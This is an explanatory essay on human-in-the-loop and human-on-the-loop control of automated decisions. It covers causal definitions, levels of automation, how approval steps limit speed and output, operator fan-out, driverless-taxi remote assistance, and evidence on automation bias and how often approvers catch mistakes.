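# Human-in-the-Loop and Human-on-the-Loop Control of Automated Decisions, and What Each Costs

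## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are two ways of sharing control between a person and an automated system. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person has contributed, usually by approving the action. A system with a human on the loop acts by default, while a person watches and can stop, change or reverse its actions. The vocabulary began in control engineering. Pilots, military officials and software developers have since adopted the idea, though not always in the same sense.

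A shop might use a software agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to handle refund requests. The agent reads each request, checks the order and works out an amount. In one set-up, it then sends the proposal to a clerk and pays only after the clerk presses "approve". If the clerk needs a minute per request, the shop can pay at most 60 refunds an hour for each clerk on duty, however fast the agent works, and a request that arrives at midnight waits until morning. The shop also pays for a minute of labour on every refund, including the ones that were plainly correct. In return, the clerk can catch a mistake, such as $900 proposed for a $90 order, before the money leaves the shop's account.

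The shop could instead let the agent pay at once, while the clerk watches a running list of payments and can press a button to halt the agent. Customers get their money in seconds, and one clerk can watch over many more refunds. But the $900 goes out unless the clerk spots it in time, and if a fault makes the agent overpay everybody, the losses grow until somebody notices. The two set-ups differ most when the clerk goes to lunch, because no refunds go out under approval and all of them go out under supervision.

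An approver must approve a decision before it takes effect, while a supervisor watches automated decisions and can step in to stop them. An approval step raises latency, the time between when a decision could be made and when it takes effect, and can lower throughput, the number of decisions completed per unit of time. Its benefit depends on the approver's catch rate, the share of harmful proposals the approver stops. Two things lower that rate: automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it adequately, and approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more requests. A supervisor's usefulness depends on takeover time, the time needed to notice a problem, understand it and act. If an agent pays ten bad refunds a minute and the supervisor's takeover time is five minutes, about fifty will go out before the agent stops.

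A human is out of the loop when the system acts and no person can intervene before the action takes effect. This would happen with the refund agent if the shop removed the halt button, or if payments cleared faster than anyone could press it.

### The causal test

The spatial meanings of "in" and "on" are little help with hard cases. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the terms by cause and effect instead. A person is in the loop if the decision process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution, and Baum and Laux call this approver a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output whenever nobody steps in, but the person could prevent, change or override it. They call this supervisor a switch.

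The test settles some ambiguous cases. A clerk whose sign-off is compulsory is in the loop, even if signing has become routine, because no money moves without the signature. A clerk who watches the payments and lets a correct one pass is on the loop, since the payment would have gone through anyway. Baum and Laux do not consider that clerk idle, because the clerk would have stopped a wrong payment. When the clerk does halt a payment, that action is as necessary to the result as an approver's refusal would have been. One blocked payment is therefore poor evidence of which kind of control a system has. An investigator has to ask what would have happened to the other payments if the clerk had been away.

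The test does not measure how well the person does the job, so a clerk who presses "approve" without reading is still in the loop. Baum and Laux use "human oversight", a term they connect with European law, only when the supervisor has the preparation and the means to reduce risk substantially.

They also distinguish a person's causal position from the independence of that person's judgment. A judge who sees a computed risk score before deciding on parole can still reason from the case itself. A surgeon operating through an augmented-reality display that overlays computed tissue boundaries on the patient sees things that would be invisible without the machine. Both are in the loop, but the judge is better placed to notice when the machine is wrong. Similarly, someone who approves refunds after reading only the agent's summary of each order has little independent basis for refusing one.

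### Live control, later review and limits set in advance

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop control by when the person can act. In live control, which they call synchronous, the supervisor can intervene before an output takes effect, however long the output is held. If the shop holds the day's refunds until six o'clock and then releases all those the clerk has not cancelled, the clerk still has live control. A fixed period in which a person may stop an action that otherwise goes ahead is a veto window.

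Control after the fact, or asynchronous control, affects the system's later behaviour. The clerk reads the log on Friday, finds that the agent has been refunding delivery charges by mistake, and changes its settings. The change improves next week's refunds but comes too late to stop the mistaken ones already made.

Under anticipatory control, a person sets limits before the system acts. The shop might cap refunds at $200 and allow each customer three a year. Baum and Laux count this as on-the-loop control only if the limits govern a system already in service, suit a particular deployment, and can be revised in light of how the system behaves. Without these conditions, the programmer of any machine might seem to be on its loop, because every design choice constrains what a system later does. A choice that nobody can revisit counts as ordinary design. The distinction is reasonable but generous,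 since as worded it seems to include a shop that could revise its cap but never looks at the results.

Only live control can change an individual refund. The Friday reviewer and the manager who set the cap are out of the loop for any one payment, but on the loop of the refund process as a whole. Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to watch. They argue this from the structure of the problem and offer no experimental evidence.

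### The ten levels of automation

An older scheme arranges the possibilities on a scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reported work on remote-controlled underwater vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fully autonomous machines for such work did not exist, so the report set out the options between manual control and full automation. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the short list of ten levels that later writers usually reproduce. They also applied it separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The refund agent with an approver, for instance, gathers order records on its own but needs approval to issue a refund.

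The levels below follow the version in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011). The last column gives the result of the causal test for each level.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
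| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action after the veto window |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Immediate action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Immediate action |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to do so | Immediate action |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Immediate action |

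If the person doesn't respond to a proposal, the system doesn't carry it out at level 5 but does at level 6. Baum and Laux place the boundary between in the loop and on the loop between these two levels, and observe that the scale treats it as just another increment. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of an action afterwards, if at all. They are out of the loop for that action, but may still be able to correct the process.

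At level 6 in the 1978 table, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The 2000 list changed this to "a restricted time to veto". The newer wording no longer requires a realistic chance of stopping the action, so it also covers a window too short for anybody to use.

Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form a true order. At level 3, low on the scale, the computer only narrows the options, but if the person has no other way to learn what the options are, the computer has much of the control over the decision. A clerk choosing among three amounts picked by the agent may never learn that the right answer was a fourth. This is a sound objection to reading the scale as a measure of how much control a person has. It doesn't affect the distinction between levels 5 and 6, which depends on what happens when the person doesn't respond.

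### Which decision the label describes

Sheridan and Verplank meant their table to cover "a single elemental decisive step". According to Johnson and colleagues, later researchers stretched it to cover whole systems. The loop terms have been stretched in the same way.

In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car asks the driver for confirmation before it changes lanes, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The same car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. In an emergency the car brakes by itself, too fast for the driver to correct, so the driver is out of the loop for that decision. A person might still have adjusted the braking system's sensitivity beforehand, which would count as anticipatory control of the braking process. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this car as having a human in the loop,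 but that would not tell a buyer whether the driver can control emergency braking.

One driver thus holds several roles at once, and these roles can conflict. A person whose action the process needs becomes part of what a supervisor is supposed to watch, and may become less critical of it. Where no second person is available at the time, Baum and Laux recommend that someone else review the overall pattern of decisions.

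### How the terms developed

In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) report that the earliest clear printed use of "human in the loop" they could find is in a 1958 US Naval Research Laboratory report. They think engineers were probably saying it in the 1940s. The loop was a control loop, a circuit that feeds a system's output back to correct its next move, and much of the early work concerned aiming missiles. The human was a component of this circuit, but one whose changing behaviour was hard to capture in equations. Birmingham and Taylor, two researchers of the period, had in mind an operator who added precision but approved nothing, and they wanted that operator's task to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier".

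By 1963, Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo space programme, had listed "man out of the loop" among the catchphrases of the field. "Human on the loop" is much newer. Anderson and Fort trace it to a 2000 paper on devices that let people feel virtual museum objects, and find it used to mean monitoring in 2011 work on drone missions. In the early 1990s, machine-learning researchers began to use "in the loop" for people who train an algorithm. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI used the same phrase for a person who can intervene in every decision cycle. Under the causal test, someone who can intervene but doesn't have to is on the loop, so a reader who sees "in the loop" in a policy document has to check which meaning the writer intends.

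In aviation, the same distinction is made between management by consent and management by exception. Billings (1991) describes both in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. Under management by consent, the automation pursues goals set by the pilot but needs the pilot's consent before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320, the first example Billings knew of, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the automation does everything the flight requires unless the pilot objects. Billings saw promise in management by consent because it keeps pilots aware of what the aircraft is about to do, but warned that pilots could begin to consent without much thought. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred management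 by consent, mainly for the control it gave them. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less.

The terms became widely known mainly through weapons policy. Human Rights Watch used them in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report on armed robots. An on-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force while an operator watches and can stop the attack. Human Rights Watch's *Review 2012 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2013) matched this to the Pentagon's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". The Pentagon classes such weapons as autonomous and continued to do so when it revised its directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon system* (2023). Human Rights Watch uses its own term, "fully autonomous", more narrowly, including an on-the-loop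 weapon only when supervision is so limited that the human is in effect out of the loop.

No US rule requires a human to be in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials and commentators often cite one. The US Department of Defense asks for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not in itself require a human to approve each target. Nuclear weapons are an exception. The US government committed in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on their use. The British military training card *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?* records this pledge and also shows that whether a person is in the loop can depend on where the loop begins. A pilot chooses to launch an air-to-air missile, and the missile then finds the target with its own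 radar and steers itself.

Developers of AI agents now mostly use "in the loop" in the approval sense. Temporal's *Human in the loop python*, a guide from a company whose software runs long automated processes, describes an agent that proposes an action and, if the action seems risky, waits for a person to approve it. The wait can last hours or days. If the person refuses or the time limit expires, the agent cancels the action, so this is level 5 and not a veto window. Actions that do not seem risky go ahead without approval, so whoever defines "risky" determines how many decisions reach a person.

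## How an approval step limits speed and output

When an agent pauses for approval, it waits for the approver to become free and then for the approver to review the request. Making the agent faster doesn't shorten either wait. The wait for a free approver can grow very long even when each review is short.

### The approver as the slowest step

Suppose a machine takes 10 seconds to prepare a decision and a person takes 30 seconds to approve it, for a total of 40 seconds. Making the machine ten times faster cuts preparation to 1 second and the total to 31, so the whole process is only 1.29 times as fast as before. Even if preparation took no time, approval would still take 30 seconds, so no improvement to the machine can make the process more than a third faster.

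Engineers know this result as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction *p* of the total time goes to steps that become *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In the example, *p* is 0.25 and *s* is 10. As *s* grows, the speed-up approaches a limit of 1/(1 − *p*), which depends only on the steps that still run at their original speed.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, applies the law to a person overseeing a trading algorithm. If the person accounts for half the latency of each decision, a better algorithm can at most double the speed. Branwen also writes that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by no more than 10%. The correct figure is 11%, because work that took 100 minutes now takes 90, and 100/90 is 1.11. The gap between time saved and output gained widens for larger steps. Removing a step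 that takes half the time saves 50% of the time but raises output by 100%.

The person's share of the total time also rises as the machine gets faster. In the example, approval takes 75% of the time with the slow machine and 97% with the fast one. Dropping approval would make the process four times as fast with the slow machine (40 seconds down to 10) and 31 times as fast with the fast one (31 seconds down to 1). Branwen's argument that competition pushes people out of the loop starts from this growing gain.

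So far the machine has waited for each answer before starting the next decision, which limits it to 90 decisions an hour before the improvement and 116 after it. If it can instead prepare new proposals while the approver reads, the approver never has to wait and gets through 120 an hour with either machine, so the faster one adds nothing to throughput. It is idle 97% of the time, compared with 67% for the slower one.

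Requiring approval less often helps much more. If only one decision in ten needs approval, the average time per decision is 13 seconds with the slow machine and 4 seconds with the fast one, so speeding up the machine more than triples the overall speed. The decisions that do need approval still take at least 31 seconds each.

### Why a busy approver has a long queue

The approver can make those 120 decisions an hour only if another proposal is always ready when they finish one. But proposals arrive at irregular times, so some have to wait when several arrive together, and at other times the approver has nothing to do. The approver can't use that idle time to review later proposals, so a queue forms even when they have enough time overall.

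A standard model from queueing theory shows how long the queue gets. Let an approver have a capacity of μ requests an hour, let λ requests arrive each hour, and let *T* be the mean time from the moment a request arrives to the moment it gets an answer. A new request finds *N* others ahead of it on average, counting the one under review. Each takes 1/μ hours, and so does the new request itself, which gives *T* = (*N* + 1)/μ. The average number of requests present must also equal the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays, so *N* = λ*T*. Putting the second equation into the first gives

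*T* = 1 / (μ − λ)

The table applies the formula to an approver who needs 90 seconds per request on average, which is a capacity of 40 an hour.

| Requests per hour | Approver's time in use | Mean time to an answer | Mean number outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes | 1 |
| 30 | 75% | 6 minutes | 3 |
| 38 | 95% | 30 minutes | 19 |
| 39.5 | 99% | 2 hours | 79 |

Going from 30 requests an hour to 38 adds about a quarter to the approver's work but makes the average request take five times as long. At 38 an hour, a request takes an average of 30 minutes, of which 28.5 are spent waiting. At 42 an hour, the average keeps rising, because the backlog grows by two requests an hour for as long as the load lasts.

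Some requests also take much longer than average. In this model, about one in twenty takes more than three times the mean. At 30 requests an hour the mean is 6 minutes, so about one in twenty takes more than 18 minutes.

The formula also shows why an approver with a queue is tempted to skim. If the approver facing 38 requests an hour cuts each review from 90 seconds to 75, capacity rises to 48 an hour and the mean time to an answer drops from 30 minutes to 6. Everyone waiting for an answer notices the shorter wait, but the reduced scrutiny goes unnoticed until a bad request gets through. Software teams face the same temptation when they review code written by AI agents.

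In this model, requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and review times vary at random around their mean (strictly, review times and the gaps between requests both follow the exponential distribution). One approver takes requests in order and never tires or takes a break, and nobody gives up waiting. Some of these assumptions overstate delays. If every review took exactly 90 seconds, the mean time to an answer at 38 requests an hour would be about 16 minutes instead of 30. The averages also describe a queue that has run for a long time, and an approver who starts each morning with an empty queue would see shorter waits at the highest loads. Two approvers who share one queue of 76 requests an hour would answer in about 15 minutes on average, half the time they would need with separate queues of 38, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. The assumption of independent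 arrivals can understate delays, because one fault or event can trigger requests from many machines at once.

### How many systems one person can handle

An approver who serves a single machine may have little to do for much of the day, so an employer will want to share that person among several. Robotics researchers have a formula for how many. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and on interaction time, which is how much attention it then needs:

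fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot can run unattended for nine minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of attention, one person can serve nine other robots while the first runs. That person can operate ten robots in total, a fan-out of ten. A car that needs constant steering has a neglect time close to zero, so one person can drive only one car.

Longer neglect time doesn't always mean better automation. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen it just by slowing the robot down. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions may also run for hours unattended but take so long to instruct that the operator gains nothing.

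The formula gives the maximum number of robots, reached only if the operator is busy every minute and the robots need attention strictly in turn. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Limiting the operator to 70% would reduce the ten robots in the example to seven.

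Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, divides it into four parts: checking which robot needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. More robots require more checking and recalling. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they finished or got stuck, but this gave figures that were too high. In practice, people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short tasks because they didn't trust it with long ones. An estimate based only on what the machine can do will therefore tend to overstate how many machines a person can run.

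Cummings and Mitchell made a further correction for drones. A drone in trouble may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed the problem. They added both waits to the attention each drone needs:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With two minutes of waiting, the robot that runs for nine minutes and needs one has a fan-out of four instead of ten.

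In an experiment to measure the waits, 12 people, most of them with some piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on missions against air defences. Operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with a problem. The average wait was 35 seconds in the queue and 263.7 seconds for the operator to notice the problem. Adding the waits to the formula cut the predicted capacity in the busier sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

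In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators no longer had to approve each action, but predicted capacity still fell by 36% because they were sometimes slow to notice when a plan needed changing. Another version flagged upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed other problems, and their queues grew. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak evidence. The finding that unnoticed problems caused the longest waits is stronger because it draws on all 12 people, although Cummings and Mitchell caution that such a small group limits how far any of the results generalise.

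### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Driverless-taxi companies share remote agents among their vehicles on a commercial scale. When a car's software cannot decide how to proceed, for instance at an unusual road closure, it sends a request to an agent. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked several companies how this works, and their replies describe different kinds of control. In Motional's reply, the car stops, sends the agent a proposed plan and waits for the agent to approve it or suggest another path, so the agent is in the loop. Waymo's letter says its agents only give advice, which the car can reject. The car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent has answered. By Baum and Laux's causal test, an agent whose answer the car does not need is not in the loop for that decision.

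Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, but fewer on the road, since some cars are always charging or parked. Comparing agents' hours with rides avoids this problem. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars gave over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride used on average less than two minutes of an agent's time on duty, including time spent waiting for requests.

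The fleet has grown since then. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) covered a recall in June, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 in October. Waymo told Markey that its operator-to-vehicle ratios are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether staffing has kept pace. It also wrote that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved. In the fan-out formula, this means neglect time has risen, so Waymo could serve more cars with the same staff.

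Waymo can manage with so few agents partly because the agents do not watch the cars. Each agent answers a request, usually within seconds, and then takes the next one from any car. This removes the main delay in the drone experiment, but only for problems that the software detects. The June recall followed reports of cars driving past ramp closures into construction sites. A car will not send a request about a closure that its software does not recognise as a problem.

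Faster transmission would reduce response times only slightly, because most of the time goes to the person's review and any wait for a free agent. Amdahl's law applies here too. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, while a complete answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Moving every agent to the United States would therefore save roughly a fifth of a second per exchange with the overseas centres.

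A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how approval requests can back up when one event triggers many of them at once. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent for confirmation first. The agents are advisers, but when a car waits for their answer, they are in effect approving its decision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the requests came in a concentrated spike. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams.

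Staffing that is generous on an ordinary day gives little protection against such a spike. If 1,000 cars sent requests at the same moment and each request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about seven minutes to answer them all. In San Francisco, stopped taxis were also blocking one another, according to a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, so agents might have had to free particular cars before others could move. That is hard to organise when each car is handled as a separate request.

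Waymo dealt with the backlog by reducing demand. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company told its cars to pull over and park, then announced a software update to let them cross dark junctions "more decisively". In its reply to Markey, Zoox says it tracks how busy its agents are and can withdraw taxis from service, bring in more agents or move work to another centre. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless truck that gets no answer carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. These measures protect safety but reduce output, since a parked taxi earns nothing and a truck on the roadside delivers late.

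Fatigue also limits staffing. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, gathered initial data on how operators cope with several requests at once. The operators were alert and rested, and the study does not establish whether the results hold in other conditions. May Mobility's reply to Markey describes a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus a half-hour lunch, which leaves 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work per shift. An employer using that pattern five days a week would need nearly five people to keep one seat filled day and night, before allowing for holidays or illness.

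### Counting the costs

Approval and supervision cost money in different ways, and a budget that lists only wages will miss most of them.

| Cost | What it consists of | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | | |
| Wages | The approver's paid time, busy or not | More requests, longer reviews, longer opening hours |
| Delay | Value lost because correct actions take effect late | An approver working close to capacity |
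| Idle machines | Equipment or software that stands still until an answer comes | Expensive machines with no other work to do |
| Lost opportunities | Actions that expire in the queue, or that a full queue prevents | Prices, offers or emergencies that change quickly |
| Interrupted work | Time the approver loses in leaving another task and returning to it | Frequent requests at scattered times |
| **Supervision** | | |
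| Monitoring staff | Paid time spent watching, including when nothing is wrong | Longer hours of operation, more systems to watch |
| False alarms | Stopping and checking actions that were correct | More actions, more sensitive alarms |
| Repair | Reversing or compensating for errors that took effect | Fast systems, slow takeover, irreversible actions |

Some losses from an approval step overlap. While a taxi waits for approval, the passenger is delayed and the company loses the use of the car. If the company records the next fare it missed as a lost opportunity, it should not count that fare again as a cost of the idle car.

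As an approver handles more requests an hour, the wage cost per request falls but the cost of delay rises. Suppose an approver who can handle 40 requests an hour earns $30 an hour, and each hour that a request is outstanding costs the business $10. If 38 requests arrive an hour, wages are $0.79 per request and delay costs $5. At 25 an hour, wages rise to $1.20 and delay falls to $0.67, for a total of $1.87, which is close to the lowest possible. The approver is then idle for more than a third of the time, but filling that time with more requests would raise the total cost per request.

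One alternative is to give the approver other work between requests. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a study of what remote operators need on their screens, one expert emphasised that remote driving is profitable only if operators use their waiting time for other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. This reduces paid idle time, but each request then interrupts another task, and the operator has to figure out what the new vehicle is doing before helping it. Cummings and Mitchell identified this reorientation as a source of delay, but their experiment does not show how long it takes, because their software could not separate it from the rest of the time spent on a drone.

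Supervision avoids the wait before each action, but checking alarms can also take a lot of time. For example, a system might carry out 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, with an alarm that flags nine of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. The supervisor would get about 100 false alarms a day along with the nine real ones. At five minutes each, the false alarms alone would take more than eight hours, a full working day. If the system halts at every alarm, the halts also delay its work. A less sensitive alarm would save much of this time but miss more harmful actions.

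Repair is the hardest item to budget for, because its size depends on how many errors take effect before someone intervenes. A shop can ask customers to return fifty mistaken refunds, but it loses staff time, goodwill and any money it never recovers. Other errors cannot be repaired, and the burden may fall on people outside the organisation running the system. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on driverless cars that stop in traffic, describes incidents in which firefighters or other first responders had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand. The taxi company's accounts do not include the time these responders spent dealing with its cars.

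## How often approvers catch mistakes

An approval step is worth the delay only if the approver stops harmful proposals and lets good ones through. The catch rate measures only the share of harmful proposals stopped. Suppose the refund agent proposes 1,000 payments, 20 of them wrong, and the clerk refuses 14 of the wrong ones along with 49 correct ones. The clerk's catch rate is 70%, but more than three-quarters of the refusals delay refunds that the shop owes.

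A catch rate is also hard to interpret without the overall refusal rate. A clerk who refused half of all payment requests at random would, on average, catch half of the wrong ones. Approvers show skill only if they refuse harmful proposals more often than harmless ones, and many professionals do not.

### From seeing a proposal to refusing it

To stop a bad proposal, an approver has to see what the machine is about to do, get information from a source other than the machine, judge the proposal against that information, and be willing to refuse it. If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded, the approver will catch about 66% of bad proposals (0.9⁴).

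The first step fails when the screen hides information the approver needs. An airliner's flight management computer holds the route and a lot of performance data but can show only a little of it at once. Olson (2001) explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that pilots must therefore realise they need a particular item and remember which page it is on. Long lists of warnings also hide important information, as in the Citigroup trading error described under "Evidence from financial trading".

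A second approver does not necessarily add independent information. Many airlines have one pilot confirm what the other enters, but Olson reports that the second pilot catches relatively few errors, because both pilots have much the same understanding of the aircraft and its automation. Two clerks who read the same summary of a refund request would have the same problem.

An approver with a queue has little time to judge each case. In a luggage-screening experiment reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people answered correctly 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points on images that contained a target and by 4 points on images that did not, so time pressure increased misses more than false alarms.

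Finally, an approver who spots a problem may still not refuse. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes, since a judge who follows the advice can point to it if the defendant reoffends. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. If it is right, an employer who wants approvers to refuse bad proposals has to protect them when a refusal turns out to be wrong.

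### Pilots asked for their consent

The closest thing to a direct test of approval is an aviation study, *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001). Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different planted conflict, either in the clearance or in how the automation carried it out.

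Olson and Sarter (1999) set out the types of conflict in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. The table combines these types with the later results.

| Source of the conflict | What is wrong | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The clearance breaks a regulation or another constraint on the flight | Often missed, but less so than errors of implementation |
| The goal | The clearance is impossible, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft | Often missed, but less so than errors of implementation |
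| The implementation | The automation does less than the pilot expects, or does the task in an undesirable way | Particularly poor |
| The implementation | The automation does more than the pilot expects | Worst of all |

Pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, so they let the machine go ahead. Extra actions added by the machine were hardest to catch because pilots mostly check for the changes they expect. Olson gives the example of a pilot who enters a new landing runway. The computer then deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the descent as no longer applicable. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to follow those restrictions. A pilot who checks the runway entry will see that it is correct and have no particular reason to look for missing restrictions.

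Olson and Sarter also compared text and graphic displays. They attributed the missed conflicts partly to poor feedback from the automation and partly to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Olson reports that in a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page showing a particular error still missed it. Olson attributes this to a cluttered layout full of similar-looking numbers. Requiring those pilots to open the page before consenting would not have helped them catch the error.

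Pilots whose system automatically loaded each clearance into the flight computer were less likely to notice an order to "descend" to an altitude above them, because they had lost track of their current altitude. When the aircraft climbed, some began troubleshooting the autopilot, which they presumed was faulty. Entering the numbers by hand had been slower, but it had kept the pilots informed.

Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were less likely to detect the automation's errors than pilots with either less or more experience. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it. In the dissertation behind this work, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson also linked poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and to low trust in the automation.

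Trained pilots in the experiment often consented to actions they should have stopped, even though they were formally asked for consent and had the authority to refuse. Every descent contained a conflict, far more than a pilot would meet in service, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often pilots miss such errors on ordinary flights.

### Automation bias

Automation bias makes mistakes harder to catch, because approvers rely on the machine's proposal instead of looking for evidence themselves. Approvers who do this aren't always lazy. If 980 of an agent's 1,000 refunds are correct, a clerk who approves everything is right 98% of the time. A clerk who checks each refund usually finds nothing wrong, so the checking feels like wasted effort.

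*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the best-known experiment on the subject. Participants did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to mention, and followed its wrong recommendations when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct. They could see the evidence they needed, so access to independent information was not enough to prevent these mistakes. Professionals can make the same kind of mistake. Olson describes a study of a flight-planning aid in which pilots often accepted risky routes when the software had failed to consider where hazardous weather was heading.

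Having approvers commit to their own answer before they see the machine's may not be enough to stop them from accepting its mistakes. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* compared people's initial judgments about faces with the final ones they made with help from a simulated recognition system. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell from initial to final answer at every level of time pressure, by 31.1% under low, 45.3% under medium and 44.4% under high. Some people had therefore changed a correct answer to match the machine's. The system made only two errors in each condition, and the differences between the levels of time pressure were not statistically significant.

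The size of the problem varies with the task. In the luggage experiment, people were slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

"Evidence from AI coding agents" covers a test, with 1,053 people, of how often users catch mistakes when software shows them permission prompts.

### People who may override an algorithm

Researchers can plant errors in a laboratory task and check whether people notice them. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows in advance which proposals are wrong, and an approver can do harm by rejecting good ones. Researchers have therefore looked at what happens when professionals overrule an algorithm.

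*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant before trial, then made the decision themselves. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

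It is hard to tell whether those overrides helped, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed a new offence if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's nearly random assignment of judges to cases. If a judge released almost everyone below a given risk score, they could use that judge's cases to estimate how the whole group would behave if released. Where no judge was that lenient, they extrapolated from the trend across judges. They could then compare each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They held the share fixed because a more lenient judge will see more misconduct even if that judge predicts it equally well.

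On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of all judges made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges resembled the others in demographics, politics and years on the bench, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested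 for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

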